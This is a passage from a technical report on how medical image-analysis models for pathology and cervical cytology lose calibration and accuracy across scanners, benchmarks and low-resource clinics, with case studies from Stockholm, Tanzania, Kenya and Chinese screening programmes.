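where π is the prevalence. With the original camera and a prevalence of 3%, a person who scores exactly 1.125 has a 1.5% probability of disease. With the camera that lowers scores, the same person would have scored 2.125 before, which corresponds to 19%. Software that still used the old formula would report 1.5%. A prevalence of 30% would cause a similar error without any change of camera, since the correct probability at a score of 1.125 would then be 17%.

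Accurate probabilities allow a clinic to base its threshold on the harm that each kind of error causes. If a missed case is R times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should call a person positive when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

A threshold of 1.5% suits a clinic that considers a missed case about 66 times as bad as a false alarm. After the camera lowers the scores, the same threshold corresponds to an actual risk of 19%, which would make sense only if a missed case were about four times as bad. The clinic now sends home people whose risk is too high by its own unchanged priorities.

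The AUC does not reflect these priorities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the AUC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of disease frequencies. The model's scores determine that range, so a clinic can't choose the frequencies that match its patients or give missed cases more weight than false alarms.

### The same breast cancers on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the scanner has this effect on real slides. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines: two compact Grundium scanners, two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model, and one Philips scanner. They tested 13 pathology models and a network trained on everyday photographs, using features from each to train classifiers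 on TCGA slides. The classifiers predicted tumour grade and the status of ER, PR and HER2, three proteins that guide treatment.

The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, although most models graded tumours less well on images from the Grundium Ocus20, which is limited to 20× magnification. But for most pairs of scanners, the models gave systematically higher probabilities on images from one scanner than on images of the same slides from the other. The probabilities from the two Hamamatsu scanners agreed almost perfectly, as they should if the differences come from the scanner model and not from random variation.

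These shifts also changed some of the predicted classes. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement among the five scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. Agreement between scanners was higher in the prostate test on the Erbil slides, but those models had trained on far more slides, and the test used weighted kappa, a more lenient measure.

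A poor model can also have high agreement across scanners. Only 8.8% of the Stockholm tumours were HER2-positive, so a classifier could give consistent results by labelling nearly all of them negative. This probably explains why the network trained on everyday photographs had fairly high agreement on HER2 despite a low AUC.

The study found that probabilities differed between scanners, but it did not check them against how often patients had each feature, so it doesn't show which scanner's probabilities were closest to the truth. But if two scanners give the same patients different average probabilities, at least one set must be miscalibrated. The team applied no colour correction, so a system that standardises colours might give more consistent probabilities across scanners.

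*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* compared the model's scores between scanners using linear correlation and AUC, but neither measure changes when all the scores from one scanner shift by the same amount.

Making a model more robust doesn't necessarily stabilise its probabilities. H0-mini classified images more consistently across scanners than the larger model it came from, but Thiringer and colleagues found that its probabilities still shifted. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, extra training on matched images raised the average PathoROB index of all seven models tested, but calibration on a separate set of tasks got worse for several.

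### Calibration with few labels

A clinic that wants to adapt a model to its own slides may have only a few labelled examples. The PRISM benchmark, which Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, describes, tests how this affects calibration. It trains simple classifiers on features from eight models, using between 1% and 100% of the training labels in six collections of patches. It measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities:

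ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |observed_m − stated_m|

Here, n_m is the number of predictions in group m, N is the total number of predictions, and the last part is the gap between the observed frequency and the average predicted probability. An ECE of 0.10 means that they differ by 10 percentage points on average.

With all the labels, models with a better AUC tended to have better calibration (rank correlation 0.52). With 1% of the labels, the correlation was −0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.54 to 0.36). H-Optimus-0, for example, had the best AUC on one lymph-node collection, at 0.982, but ranked seventh of eight for calibration. A clinic that chose a model by its AUC could therefore end up with poorly calibrated probabilities.

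Choosing by calibration alone would also be a mistake. On a breast collection with seven classes, a classifier using CLIP, a model for everyday images, ranked first for calibration with 1% of the labels, yet it put 92% of the test patches in one class. Its probabilities were accurate largely because it rarely assigned any class a high probability, so they were of little use for diagnosis.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct probabilities, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. It failed to reduce the ECE in 49 of Koyun's 288 combinations of model, collection and number of labels. It also can't correct the uniform shift in the camera example, because that shift adds a constant to the log-odds and division only rescales the constant.

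More training data from the original source can also worsen calibration. Koyun trained classifiers on one task and tested them on another, such as training on types of bowel polyp and testing on tumours in lymph nodes. Adding labels from the first task worsened calibration on the second in 28 of 32 combinations. When only the hospital changed, this happened in 10 of 160. The harm was common when the AUC on the new images was below about 0.85 and rare above it. Among the hospital comparisons, all the cases below 0.85 involved CLIP, so 0.85 isn't a general safety limit.

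PRISM is a single-author preprint that tests patches, and its results depend heavily on how the classifiers were trained. When Koyun repeated part of the analysis with a stronger limit on the size of the classifier's weights, the difference between training on 1% and 100% of the labels reversed. Training on 1% of the labels can mean using as few as seven images. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that AUC and calibration need separate tests than it does that any particular model is well calibrated.

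### What a new threshold can repair

In the camera example, moving the threshold from 1.125 to 0.125 restores the original sensitivity and specificity exactly. A clinic with two cameras would need a threshold for each. If half its images came from the original camera and half from the one that lowers scores, the AUC would still be 0.975 for each camera's images, but about 0.960 for all the images together. It would be lower because a person's score would partly depend on which camera took the picture.

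*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to correct shifted scores without knowing any diagnoses. The method matches the distribution of scores from a new device to that of the original device. For instance, a score higher than 80% of the new scores becomes the score that was higher than 80% of the old ones. This preserves the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

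Most of their tests used mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. On one unfamiliar make of scanner, the AUC held up, but Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295 at the preset threshold. Matching the scores raised it to 0.651. Sharpening the images to imitate a software update also upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. A phone update could have a similar effect, since phones sharpen pictures automatically.

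Roschewitz and colleagues also tested lymph-node patches from two unfamiliar hospitals in Camelyon17. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted there too, but Youden's index was about 0.86 before and after correction. The shift had mostly increased one kind of error while reducing the other, and matching the scores reversed that change.

The method assumes that the disease is about equally common in both places. If it were used to move the example model from the screening clinic, where 3% of patients have the disease, to the referral hospital, where 30% do, matching the distributions would keep the share of positive results at 15.5%, or 1,549 in 10,000 patients. Since 3,000 of those 10,000 patients have the disease, the model would miss at least 1,451 of them, however well it ranked patients.

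A new threshold also cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank diseased cases above healthy ones. If the AUC in the example fell to 0.895, as it did for the original thyroid model on phone images, the clinic could lower the threshold until sensitivity was 95%. But specificity would then be about 55% instead of 87%, and false alarms would rise from 1,264 to about 4,360.

*Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer* (Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, 2022) shows the same limit in slides from 8,343 patients in nine cohorts. Microsatellite instability is a genetic feature of some bowel cancers that affects treatment. The team wanted to rule it out in as many patients as possible, so that fewer would need a laboratory test. For each cohort, they trained a model on the other eight and set the threshold to give 95% sensitivity. The table shows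 five of the nine cohorts.

| Cohort | AUC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity | Patients correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 89% | 77% |
| Netherlands | 0.92 | 69% | 62% |
| South-west Germany | 0.89 | 50% | 46% |
| Düsseldorf | 0.85 | 28% | 23% |
| Northern Israel | 0.74 | 15% | 13% |

Results at a threshold show these differences much more clearly than the AUC does. *Area under the curve may hide poor generalisation to external datasets* (Kleppe, 2022) counted 12 studies that used deep learning to predict this feature from slides, and 11 of them reported the AUC. In Düsseldorf, despite an AUC of 0.85, more than two-thirds of patients without the feature would still have needed the laboratory test.

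The results with separate thresholds were also optimistic, because Echle and colleagues chose those thresholds using the test patients' own results. A clinic would have to choose its threshold on local cases and then apply it to new ones. With one fixed threshold for all the cohorts, the share of patients ruled out fell from 53% to 26% on average. For a separate set of biopsies, it fell from 44% to 6%.

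A model trained and tested on slides from the Israeli cohort had an AUC of only 0.70, so unfamiliar images may not have been the main problem there. However, this model was trained on far fewer patients.

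## Why benchmark tests can overstate accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed scoring method, so different teams can compare their models. A model's score predicts how well it will perform on new patients only if the test cases are independent of the training data and resemble those patients' cases. Many pathology benchmarks do not meet one or both of these conditions, usually in ways that raise the score.

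### The same patients and hospitals in training and testing

Researchers usually split a dataset into a training part and a test part. If they split it patch by patch, most patients end up in both. A patient with 100 patches might have 80 in training and 20 in the test. Each of those 20 shares its stain, thickness and often its tumour with the 80 labelled training patches. The score then measures how well the model labels more tissue from patients in the training data, but a clinic needs it to label tissue from new patients.

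*AI slipping on tiles* (2019) found that performance estimates are inflated when the same patients appear in both the training and test data, and that many published studies did not say whether they had kept patients separate. Later papers differ on the largest inflation it found. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 41%, while *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 41 percentage points. A true score of 50% would become 70.5% under the first figure and 91% under the second.

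*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also questions whether teams in the PANDA competition kept training and evaluation patients separate while developing their models. Any overlap could have inflated their scores on data from the two development hospitals, but not on the external validation data, which came from different patients at other sites.

Newer models that answer written questions about slides have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues traced patients through the public datasets for these models, most of which draw on TCGA. Every patient in one widely used test set, WSI-VQA, also appeared in the training part of another collection, WSI-Bench. WSI-Bench's own training and test parts shared 83.1% of their patients. The training data for these patients may include text describing their diagnoses, so a model trained on it could answer correctly from memory.

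Using the same hospitals for training and testing can inflate scores even when the patients are different. WSI-VQA's training and test sets share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between slides using features from TITAN, one of the slide models that Grisi and colleagues tested. On a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction, the average was 0.23 for slides from different hospitals, 0.74 for different patients at one hospital and 0.90 for slides from one patient. Some of the similarity within a hospital may reflect shared types of cancer, but the effect on scores can be substantial. Howard and colleagues found that the average AUC fell by 0.069 when the training and test slides came from different hospitals.

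Researchers sometimes accept overlap between training and test data for practical reasons. In the PRISM benchmark, Koyun split the patches from each Camelyon17 hospital at random, because splitting by slide would have made the proportion of tumour vary from 0.1% to 83% between the parts. Koyun therefore treats the scores within each hospital as an upper limit.

### Leaving out the difficult images

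A model might be right on 95% of clear smears but only 70% of blurred or ambiguous ones. If 15% of smears are blurred or ambiguous, its overall accuracy would be about 91%, and those smears would account for just over half of its errors. The model would score 95% on a test that left them out.

Ambiguous images are common in cervical cytology. In RIVA, a dataset included in the review by Sultana and colleagues, annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether a lesion was present but only 74% of the time across eight diagnostic categories. Some datasets, such as the ThinPrep collection by Welch and colleagues, include only images on which all the experts agree. This excludes many of the borderline cells for which a clinic would want a second opinion.

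Curators may also leave out technical faults. *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of questions about tissue images that includes 30 altered versions of each image. The team varied colour, brightness and sharpness, among other things, but left out blur and noise because strong versions could make the tissue unrecognisable. Doing well on all 30 versions therefore doesn't show that a model can cope with a badly focused photograph.

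Selecting cases can also make a test harder. In PathOPEN, pathologists favoured interesting cases that would challenge a trainee, so a model might do better on routine slides than on these.

### More disease, and more obvious disease

Test sets often contain far more disease than a clinic sees, which raises the share of positive results that are correct. The disease in a test set may also be easier to recognise. If a model detects 99% of obvious lesions and 80% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 97% on a test where nine lesions in ten are obvious. In a screening clinic where only four in ten are obvious, the same model and camera would have a sensitivity of 88%.

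The source of the labels can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Of the 28 cervical datasets that Sultana and colleagues reviewed, only three had labels based on biopsies. In 14, several experts agreed on the labels from how the cells looked, and in five a single expert decided. If experts overlook a subtle lesion, they label it normal, and the test counts a model as correct when it makes the same mistake.

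### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A team that chooses its operating threshold using the test patients' results will usually overestimate how well the model works. For example, a team with 20 diseased test patients might set the threshold just below the second-lowest of their scores, so that 19 test positive, and report a sensitivity of 95%. Because the threshold was fitted to those 20 patients, the expected sensitivity for new patients from the same population is 1 − 2/21, or 90.5%. On average, the model would miss nearly twice the reported share of diseased patients. There is about a one in ten chance that the true sensitivity is below 82%.

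Picking the model that scores highest on the test set and reporting that score also tends to overstate accuracy. If five models are all truly 90% accurate and each is tested on a separate set of 200 images, the best of the five will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. The bias is smaller when all five are tested on the same images, because they tend to get the same images wrong.

### The Tanzanian study with 97.75% accuracy

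A model's average score can also hide poor performance on one class. Sang'udi, Muhunzi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of an artificial intelligence-driven cytopathological tool*, trained five networks to sort images of single cervical cells into six classes, from normal to carcinoma. The team, based mainly in Dar es Salaam, hopes to see such tools in Tanzanian clinics, but the images came from CRIC, a public collection of Brazilian Pap smears. The paper reports that the top-ranked network, EfficientNetB7, had an accuracy of 97.75% and a sensitivity of 93.24% on 961 test images.

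The 97.75% is not the share of images that the network classified correctly. It is an average over six yes-or-no tasks, one for each class, such as "carcinoma or not". When the network calls a high-grade cell low-grade, it gets two of these tasks wrong and the other four right. If e is the share of images it puts in the wrong class and K is the number of classes, the average is

accuracy = 1 − 2e / K

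The reported accuracy of 97.75% corresponds to 65 wrong images out of 961, so the network classified 93.24% correctly. By the same measure, a network that guessed at random among six equally common classes would score 72%, even though it would misclassify five in six images.

The paper gives the same figure for sensitivity and describes it as an average in which each class counts equally. But its sensitivity, precision and F1 score are all exactly 0.9324. These scores always match when the images are pooled, because every wrong answer is both a miss for one class and a false alarm for another. The paper's separate results for each class are lower. The table below compares them with the figures in the paper's text, and the number correct is calculated from the class results.

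| Class | Test images | Correct | Sensitivity, class results | Sensitivity, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 173 | 160 | 92.5% | not given |
| Atypical, uncertain significance | 149 | 130 | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Low-grade lesion | 164 | 120 | 73.2% | not given |
| Atypical, possibly high-grade | 162 | 152 | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| High-grade lesion | 175 | 132 | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| Carcinoma | 138 | 136 | 98.6% | 100% |

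The six sensitivities in the class results average 86.8%, which would mean the network got 131 images wrong, about twice as many as the headline figure implies. The two sets of results can't both describe the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For high-grade lesions, the network made either 15 or 43 errors among 175 cells, depending on which set is used. It may have put some of the 43 in the "possibly high-grade" class, which also leads to closer examination, but the class results don't show which classes they were assigned to.

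Which network is best depends on which figures are right. In the results for each class, InceptionV3 classified the most images correctly (842), and EfficientNetB7 came fourth of five (830). Sang'udi and colleagues suggest MobileNet, the smallest network, for portable devices. Its headline accuracy was 96.4%, but it recognised only 44% of the atypical cells of uncertain significance.

The data are another reason to doubt benchmark accuracy. Rezende, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Cric searchable image database as a public platform*, report that CRIC's images came from 118 women. Three specialists chose the smears that best showed each type of abnormality, and software removed labelled cells that were not fully visible. Only three of the women had normal smears, and three had carcinoma. In other ways CRIC is more realistic than many cervical collections, because it uses conventional smears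 with overlapping cells, blood and mucus.

The Tanzanian team split the images by class and does not mention keeping each woman's cells in the same set. If the carcinoma cells came from only three women, a random split would almost certainly put cells from all three in both the training and test sets. The near-perfect carcinoma result may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing those three smears.

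The cell counts don't match either. Rezende and colleagues list 161 carcinoma cells and 6,779 normal ones, whereas the Tanzanian study lists 6,177 carcinoma cells and 862 normal ones. The Tanzanian study's counts for normal and high-grade cells exactly match those of a CRIC subset that Diniz, Rezende and colleagues used in *A Deep Learning Ensemble Method to Assist Cytopathologists* (2021), but that subset has only 77 carcinoma cells. The database may have grown since 2021, but the Tanzanian study does not explain where about 6,000 more carcinoma cells came from.

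The test also contains much more disease than routine screening. Diniz and colleagues put the share of normal smears in routine work at 90–97%, but only 18% of the Tanzanian study's test cells were normal. With the five abnormal classes combined, the class results imply that EfficientNetB7 flagged 767 of 788 abnormal cells and 13 of 173 normal ones, so 98% of the flagged cells were abnormal. If only 5% of cells were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, 41% of the flagged cells would be abnormal.

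A clinic also needs a result for each woman, not each cell. If the network wrongly flags 7.5% of normal cells, it would raise false alarms on a healthy woman's smear, so the software would need a rule for turning cell results into a diagnosis. The study did not test such a rule.

Sang'udi and colleagues acknowledge that Brazilian images may not represent cervical abnormalities in sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV is more common and the types of papillomavirus differ, and that single cells lack the context of a whole smear. They call for labelled Tanzanian smears and prospective clinical tests before large-scale use. They nevertheless conclude that their findings support the feasibility of using these tools in Tanzanian primary health facilities, although the test included no Tanzanian smears.

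### What dataset descriptions leave out

These problems are visible because CRIC's creators described how they built it, but many datasets come with less information. Sultana and colleagues checked descriptions of 28 cervical cytology datasets for 16 details about preparation, imaging and labelling. The average description included 11.4 of them (71.2%). The description of SIPaKMeD, one of the most widely used collections, included eight.

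Even 71.2% overstates the reporting, because naming the Papanicolaou stain counted as reporting the staining method. Only two of the 28 datasets (7.1%) described staining in enough detail to satisfy the reviewers. One of them, CRIC, names the dyes and the staining machine but not the type of haematoxylin or the time in each dye. Six datasets (21.4%) stated whether anyone had corrected the colours. Only 13 datasets (46.4%) gave the number of patients, which was not among the 16 details.

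Predicting a model's accuracy in a new clinic requires knowing how the clinic's images differ from the development images and how much each difference reduces accuracy. The clinic can describe its own stain, microscope and focusing method, but it can't compare them with those used for the development images if the dataset's description omits that information.

Missing details also make it hard to learn how much each difference reduces accuracy, because that requires comparing many studies. Sultana and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of why accuracy varied between studies of cervical AI. Too few of those studies recorded preparation method or scanner consistently for the analysis to test their effects.

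Readers cannot judge how precise a score is without knowing how many patients the images came from. A thousand images might come from 500 women or from five. Data from five women provide little evidence of how the model will perform on the next patient, no matter how many of their cells it classifies correctly.

A review by Sultana and colleagues cites one commercial system whose maker claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%. An independent test found 12%, so the system flagged 88 of every 100 healthy women. The source they cite attributed this partly to differences in preparation, scanner and stain. But Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their review covers only what dataset creators wrote down, not what the creators did. The review also did not test whether models trained on better-described datasets transfer better.

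### Whether the best model on a benchmark is the best elsewhere

An inflated score could still be useful if it ranked models correctly, because a clinic could choose the top model and expect lower accuracy than the benchmark reported. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports this idea for photographs and satellite images. The team trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on changed data. On several image collections, the results lay almost exactly on a line after the team rescaled both accuracies. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from different years and regions.

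They also give a simple theory of why this might happen. If A_home is a model's accuracy on familiar data and A_new its accuracy on changed data, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(A_new) = k × Φ⁻¹(A_home)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ used earlier for the normal distribution. The constant k is smaller when the change brings the two classes closer together or adds more noise. If k is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy at home gets 87.5% on the new data, and one with 90% gets 81.5%. Both do worse, but their order stays the same.

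For tissue images, accuracy at familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy at a new one. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a version of the Camelyon17 lymph-node dataset, models are trained on patches from some hospitals and then tested on patches from another. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs. Strong random changes to the training images reduced it but did not eliminate it.

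The theory assumes that the direction of the change is unrelated to the features the models rely on. A change of stain probably violates this assumption, because some models rely on colour more than others. Another possible reason, suggested by Miller and colleagues, is that patches from the same slide or hospital are so alike that the test contains fewer independent examples than it seems to.

D'Amour and colleagues called the broader problem underspecification. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. For example, two classifiers that give different weights to stain colour can get the same score at a hospital where the stain never varies. At a hospital with a darker stain, one might stay accurate while the other labels healthy tissue as cancerous.

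Pathology foundation models seem to have reduced the problem on this task. Koyun trained simple classifiers on data from each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and tested them at each of the others, for 20 combinations. With all the training labels, the average AUC at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, the model for everyday images, to 0.996 for Virchow2. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier accuracy range of 50–95%, because AUC doesn't show whether the original threshold still worked.

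The rankings also held up fairly well. The correlations Koyun reports imply that at least 23 of the 28 pairs of models ranked in the same order at the home and new hospitals. CLIP and the early pathology model PLIP took the bottom two places on both Camelyon17 and a separate lymph-node collection. The calibration rankings did not agree between those two collections.

Among the better models, accuracy on clean images is a weaker guide to robustness. Grisi and colleagues found that Midnight-12k and GenBio-PathFM separated tumour from normal tissue almost equally well on Camelyon, with 97.6% and 98.3% accuracy, but their robustness indices were 0.48 and 0.84.

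A model's robustness index doesn't determine its ranking either. UNI had a much lower robustness index than CONCH on Camelyon, yet it ranked higher on Koyun's combined measure of accuracy, calibration and transfer between hospitals. Each hospital in that test supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so the classifiers could not have learned to link a hospital with cancer. But UNI did poorly when Gustafsson and Rantalainen used it to grade prostate cancer and moved from Dutch to Swedish slides. A model's rank on one task is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, even when both tasks use professional scans.

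### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat. For PRISM, Koyun needed about 15 hours on a graphics processor to extract the models' features. The 864 training runs that followed took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Every model was tested on the same images, so a difference between two scores can't be due to one model getting harder cases. Anyone can rerun the public parts, whereas a clinical trial takes months and involves patients.

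A poor benchmark score is more informative than a good one. If a model can't recognise tumours in clean scans from the hospital that supplied its training data, it is unlikely to recognise them in blurred photographs from another. CLIP's low scores were enough to rule it out for this task without a field test. An exception is a model built for a particular device, such as the BlurryScope system, which might do badly on sharp scans because it was trained on blurred ones.

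Benchmarks can also test for specific weaknesses if their designers choose the cases for that purpose. Testing a model on slides from hospitals excluded entirely from its training data can show how well it works with unfamiliar laboratories. Reporting results separately for each class also helps. In the Tanzanian study, this revealed a weakness in MobileNet that its overall accuracy hid. A clinic can use such tests to narrow a long list of models to a few, but it can't tell from them which of those will work best on its own slides.

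## What trials in low-resource clinics have found

Few studies have tested a slide-reading model from start to finish in a low-resource clinic. *AI supported diagnostic innovations for impact in global women's health* (Linder, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI microscopy in primary care laboratories in which only 22 of 3,403 articles covered the whole diagnostic process. Two of the 22 concerned women's health, and both used cervical smears. Much larger trials exist, but they used photographs of the cervix, not slides.

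### A Pap smear model in rural Kenya

At a clinic in Kinondo, about 40 kilometres south of Mombasa, nurses took conventional Pap smears from 740 women with HIV. Staff stained the smears on site and scanned them with a portable Grundium Ocus scanner. *Point-of-Care Digital Cytology With Artificial Intelligence for Cervical Cancer Screening* (Holmström, Linder and colleagues, 2021) used 350 of the smears to develop a model and the other 390 to test it. Each woman supplied one smear, so no patient was in both groups.

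The scanner's lens has a numerical aperture of 0.40. By the formulas given earlier, it can separate points about 0.84 µm apart, compared with 0.45 µm for a typical hospital scanner. But its depth of focus is greater, about 3.4 µm instead of 1 µm, which helps when cells overlap.

A researcher and a cytotechnologist (a technician who specialises in screening smears) marked 16,133 small areas of normal and abnormal cells to train the model. The model searches the whole slide for abnormal areas, and a threshold determines whether the slide counts as positive. This is closer to what a clinic needs than a model that classifies single cells, like the one in the study by Sang'udi and colleagues.

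The team compared the model with two separate readings. In Mombasa, a pathologist examined the glass slides under a microscope and rejected 29 of the 390 as inadequate, leaving 361. Elsewhere, a cytotechnologist screened the scans, and a second pathologist reviewed those that looked abnormal and a random 10% of the rest. Neither pathologist saw the model's results. In both readings, atypical cells of uncertain significance counted as normal.

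| | Compared with experts reading the scans | Compared with a pathologist reading the glass slides |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade slides found by the reader | 19 | 14 |
| High-grade slides found by the reader | 28 | 5 |
| Model's sensitivity, any abnormality | 95.7% (45 of 47) | 100% (19 of 19) |
| Model's specificity, any abnormality | 84.7% (266 of 314) | 78.4% (268 of 342) |
| Model's sensitivity, high-grade | 85.7% (24 of 28) | 100% (5 of 5) |
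| Confidence interval for high-grade sensitivity | 67.3% to 96.0% | 47.8% to 100% |
| Model's specificity, high-grade | 98.5% (328 of 333) | 93.3% (332 of 356) |

The model classified the other four of the 28 high-grade slides as low-grade, so it still flagged all 28 as abnormal. It flagged 93 of the 361 slides in total, so a pathologist who checked only the flagged slides would have read about a quarter of the total. Between 20% and 48% of the flagged slides were abnormal, depending on which reading is correct.

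The main weakness of the evidence is the disagreement between the readings of the scans and those of the glass slides. One set gave more than five times as many high-grade results as the other, and the study had no biopsies to show which was right. The model agreed better with the scan readings (kappa 0.72) than with the glass readings (0.36). Holmström and colleagues point out that the experts who read the scans had also helped to train the model, so it may have learned their habits as well as the signs of disease.

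The scan readings also can't show whether the scanner lost important detail, because the experts and the model worked from the same images. If the scan blurred an abnormal nucleus, both could have missed it. The glass readings are a better check, and the model missed none of the 19 slides that the local pathologist called abnormal. But with so few abnormal slides, its true sensitivity could be as low as 82.4%.

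Removing the 29 inadequate smears probably also improved the model's results. A clinic without a pathologist would need some other way to recognise them. If the model classified an unreadable smear as negative, the woman would be told she was healthy when nobody had been able to examine her cells.

Holmström and colleagues showed that a model trained on field-captured images can work at the clinic that supplied them. Because they trained and tested the model on smears from the same clinic, they didn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from a curated dataset to the field. They call the study a proof of concept and warn that results might differ with other methods of preparation or in women without HIV. Syfrah lists a planned trial of 1,800 women that would use tissue diagnoses as its reference standard and include remote, AI-assisted reading of smears.

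### Power cuts, reagents and remote experts

Several of the same researchers later reported on extending the work to other primary care hospitals in Kenya and Tanzania. Linder and colleagues found that changes from one batch of staining reagents to the next often made the model much less accurate, even though the team had trained it on local slides. They give no figures for the loss, but the finding means that distribution shift can occur even in the laboratory where a model was trained, and that good results on one year's smears may not hold with the next delivery of stain.

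Reagents sometimes arrived late or were of poor quality, and power cuts interrupted the work. The clinics also tested for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, but problems buying consumables often delayed these laboratory tests. A hospital that can't reliably obtain HPV tests may also struggle to get the dyes needed for a Pap smear, so AI doesn't remove the dependence on supplies.

In the original Kenyan study, staff could upload slide scans fast enough for remote analysis on the same day. They compressed each scan to between 0.2 and 0.8 gigabytes, and uploading it took about 10 to 40 minutes, mostly over a mobile network. This approach still depends on a working internet connection, and Linder and colleagues recommend developing systems that can analyse slides on site without one.

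Software on remote servers analysed each scan, and an expert elsewhere then checked the result. The system therefore still needed specialists, who are scarce in the region. Linder and colleagues give figures of 1.38 pathologists per million people in Kenya and 0.46 in Tanzania. The project also needed nurses to take the smears, laboratory technicians to stain and scan them, data managers, and clinicians to treat the patients. The team wrote procedures for each role and set up a training centre in Kinondo for staff from the other hospitals.

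A funded research project can provide training and support that an ordinary clinic may lack. Holmström and colleagues estimated that equipment and reagents cost $2 to $5 per smear, excluding the wages of the people who kept the system running. The later account is the team's description of its own work and gives no accuracy results for the additional hospitals, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the model performed there.

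### The commercial system with 12% specificity

The reported fall in the commercial cytology system's specificity, from at least 63.5% to 12%, is weaker evidence of failure in the field than it may seem. Sultana and colleagues took the figures second-hand from *Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Solutions for Gynaecologic Cytology Screening* (Chong and Bychkov, 2025), a review of products on the market. They don't name the system, the laboratory that tested it or the number of slides.

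Without those details, the cause is hard to judge. Differences in preparation, scanner and stain may have raised the scores of healthy women. In the normal-distribution model used earlier, a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations would reduce specificity from 63.5% to 12%. If the scores of women with disease rose by the same amount, a new threshold could correct the problem. But specificity could also have been low because the smears were unusually difficult, and then a new threshold would help much less.

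The test may also have taken place in a well-equipped laboratory. The result is a reason to check a manufacturer's claim before using its product, but the test can't count as a trial in a low-resource clinic.

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers a much larger group, 0.7 million women in a Chinese screening programme that used a commercial slide system. The main outcome for comparison is CIN2+, cervical precancer of grade 2 or worse, confirmed by examining tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* lists a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 94.8% for CIN2+.

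Some of the researchers worked for the system's vendor. Cytologists were available to examine every slide that the system flagged as abnormal, and they also checked a random sample of slides. The programme shows that AI-assisted cytology can operate on a very large scale, but a clinic such as the one in Kinondo doesn't have the same laboratories or staff.

### A small pilot with blood smears

Researchers have also tested whether a phone and a microscope can supply usable images of blood smears, in which the model looks for parasites instead of precancerous cells. *Artificial intelligence algorithm for real-time detection and counting of Trypanosoma cruzi parasites* (Lin, Solano and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system developed for Chagas disease, an infection that can damage the heart and digestive system. A 3D-printed adapter holds the phone against the eyepiece of a standard microscope,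 and the phone analyses the picture without an internet connection.

On human validation images, the model found 87% of the parasites, and 86% of the objects it marked were parasites. The team then tested the system in a laboratory on three thin blood smears, using an expert's marks for comparison. It found 96.4% of the parasites the expert had marked, but only 67.1% of the objects it marked were parasites.

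The validation images were not fully independent of the training images, because most of the human parasites in them came from a patient whose other slides were used for training. Lin and colleagues divided the data by slide, and all nine slides of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, came from this patient. Eight were in the training set and one was in the validation set. The validation slide supplied 191 of the 269 human parasites in the validation images, or 71%.

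The pilot shows that the system can run in real time. It doesn't show how often the system would correctly diagnose a patient, since three smears are too few and the results are for individual parasites rather than patients. The comparison with expert markings also can't reveal infections whose parasites were outside the photographed areas.

### From slides to photographs of the cervix

Trials of automated visual evaluation (AVE), which applies a model to a photograph of the cervix, are much larger and use biopsies to check for disease. The photographs show living tissue rather than slides, so fixation, cutting and staining cannot affect the result. But clinics still face problems such as poor lighting, bad focus, changes of phone and differences in how staff take the picture.

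AVE builds on visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA), a common screening test in places without laboratories. A nurse applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix, waits two or three minutes and looks for patches that turn white. The test is cheap and allows same-day treatment, but results vary widely between nurses. With AVE, the nurse photographs the cervix after applying the acid, and the phone gives a positive or negative result in less than a minute.

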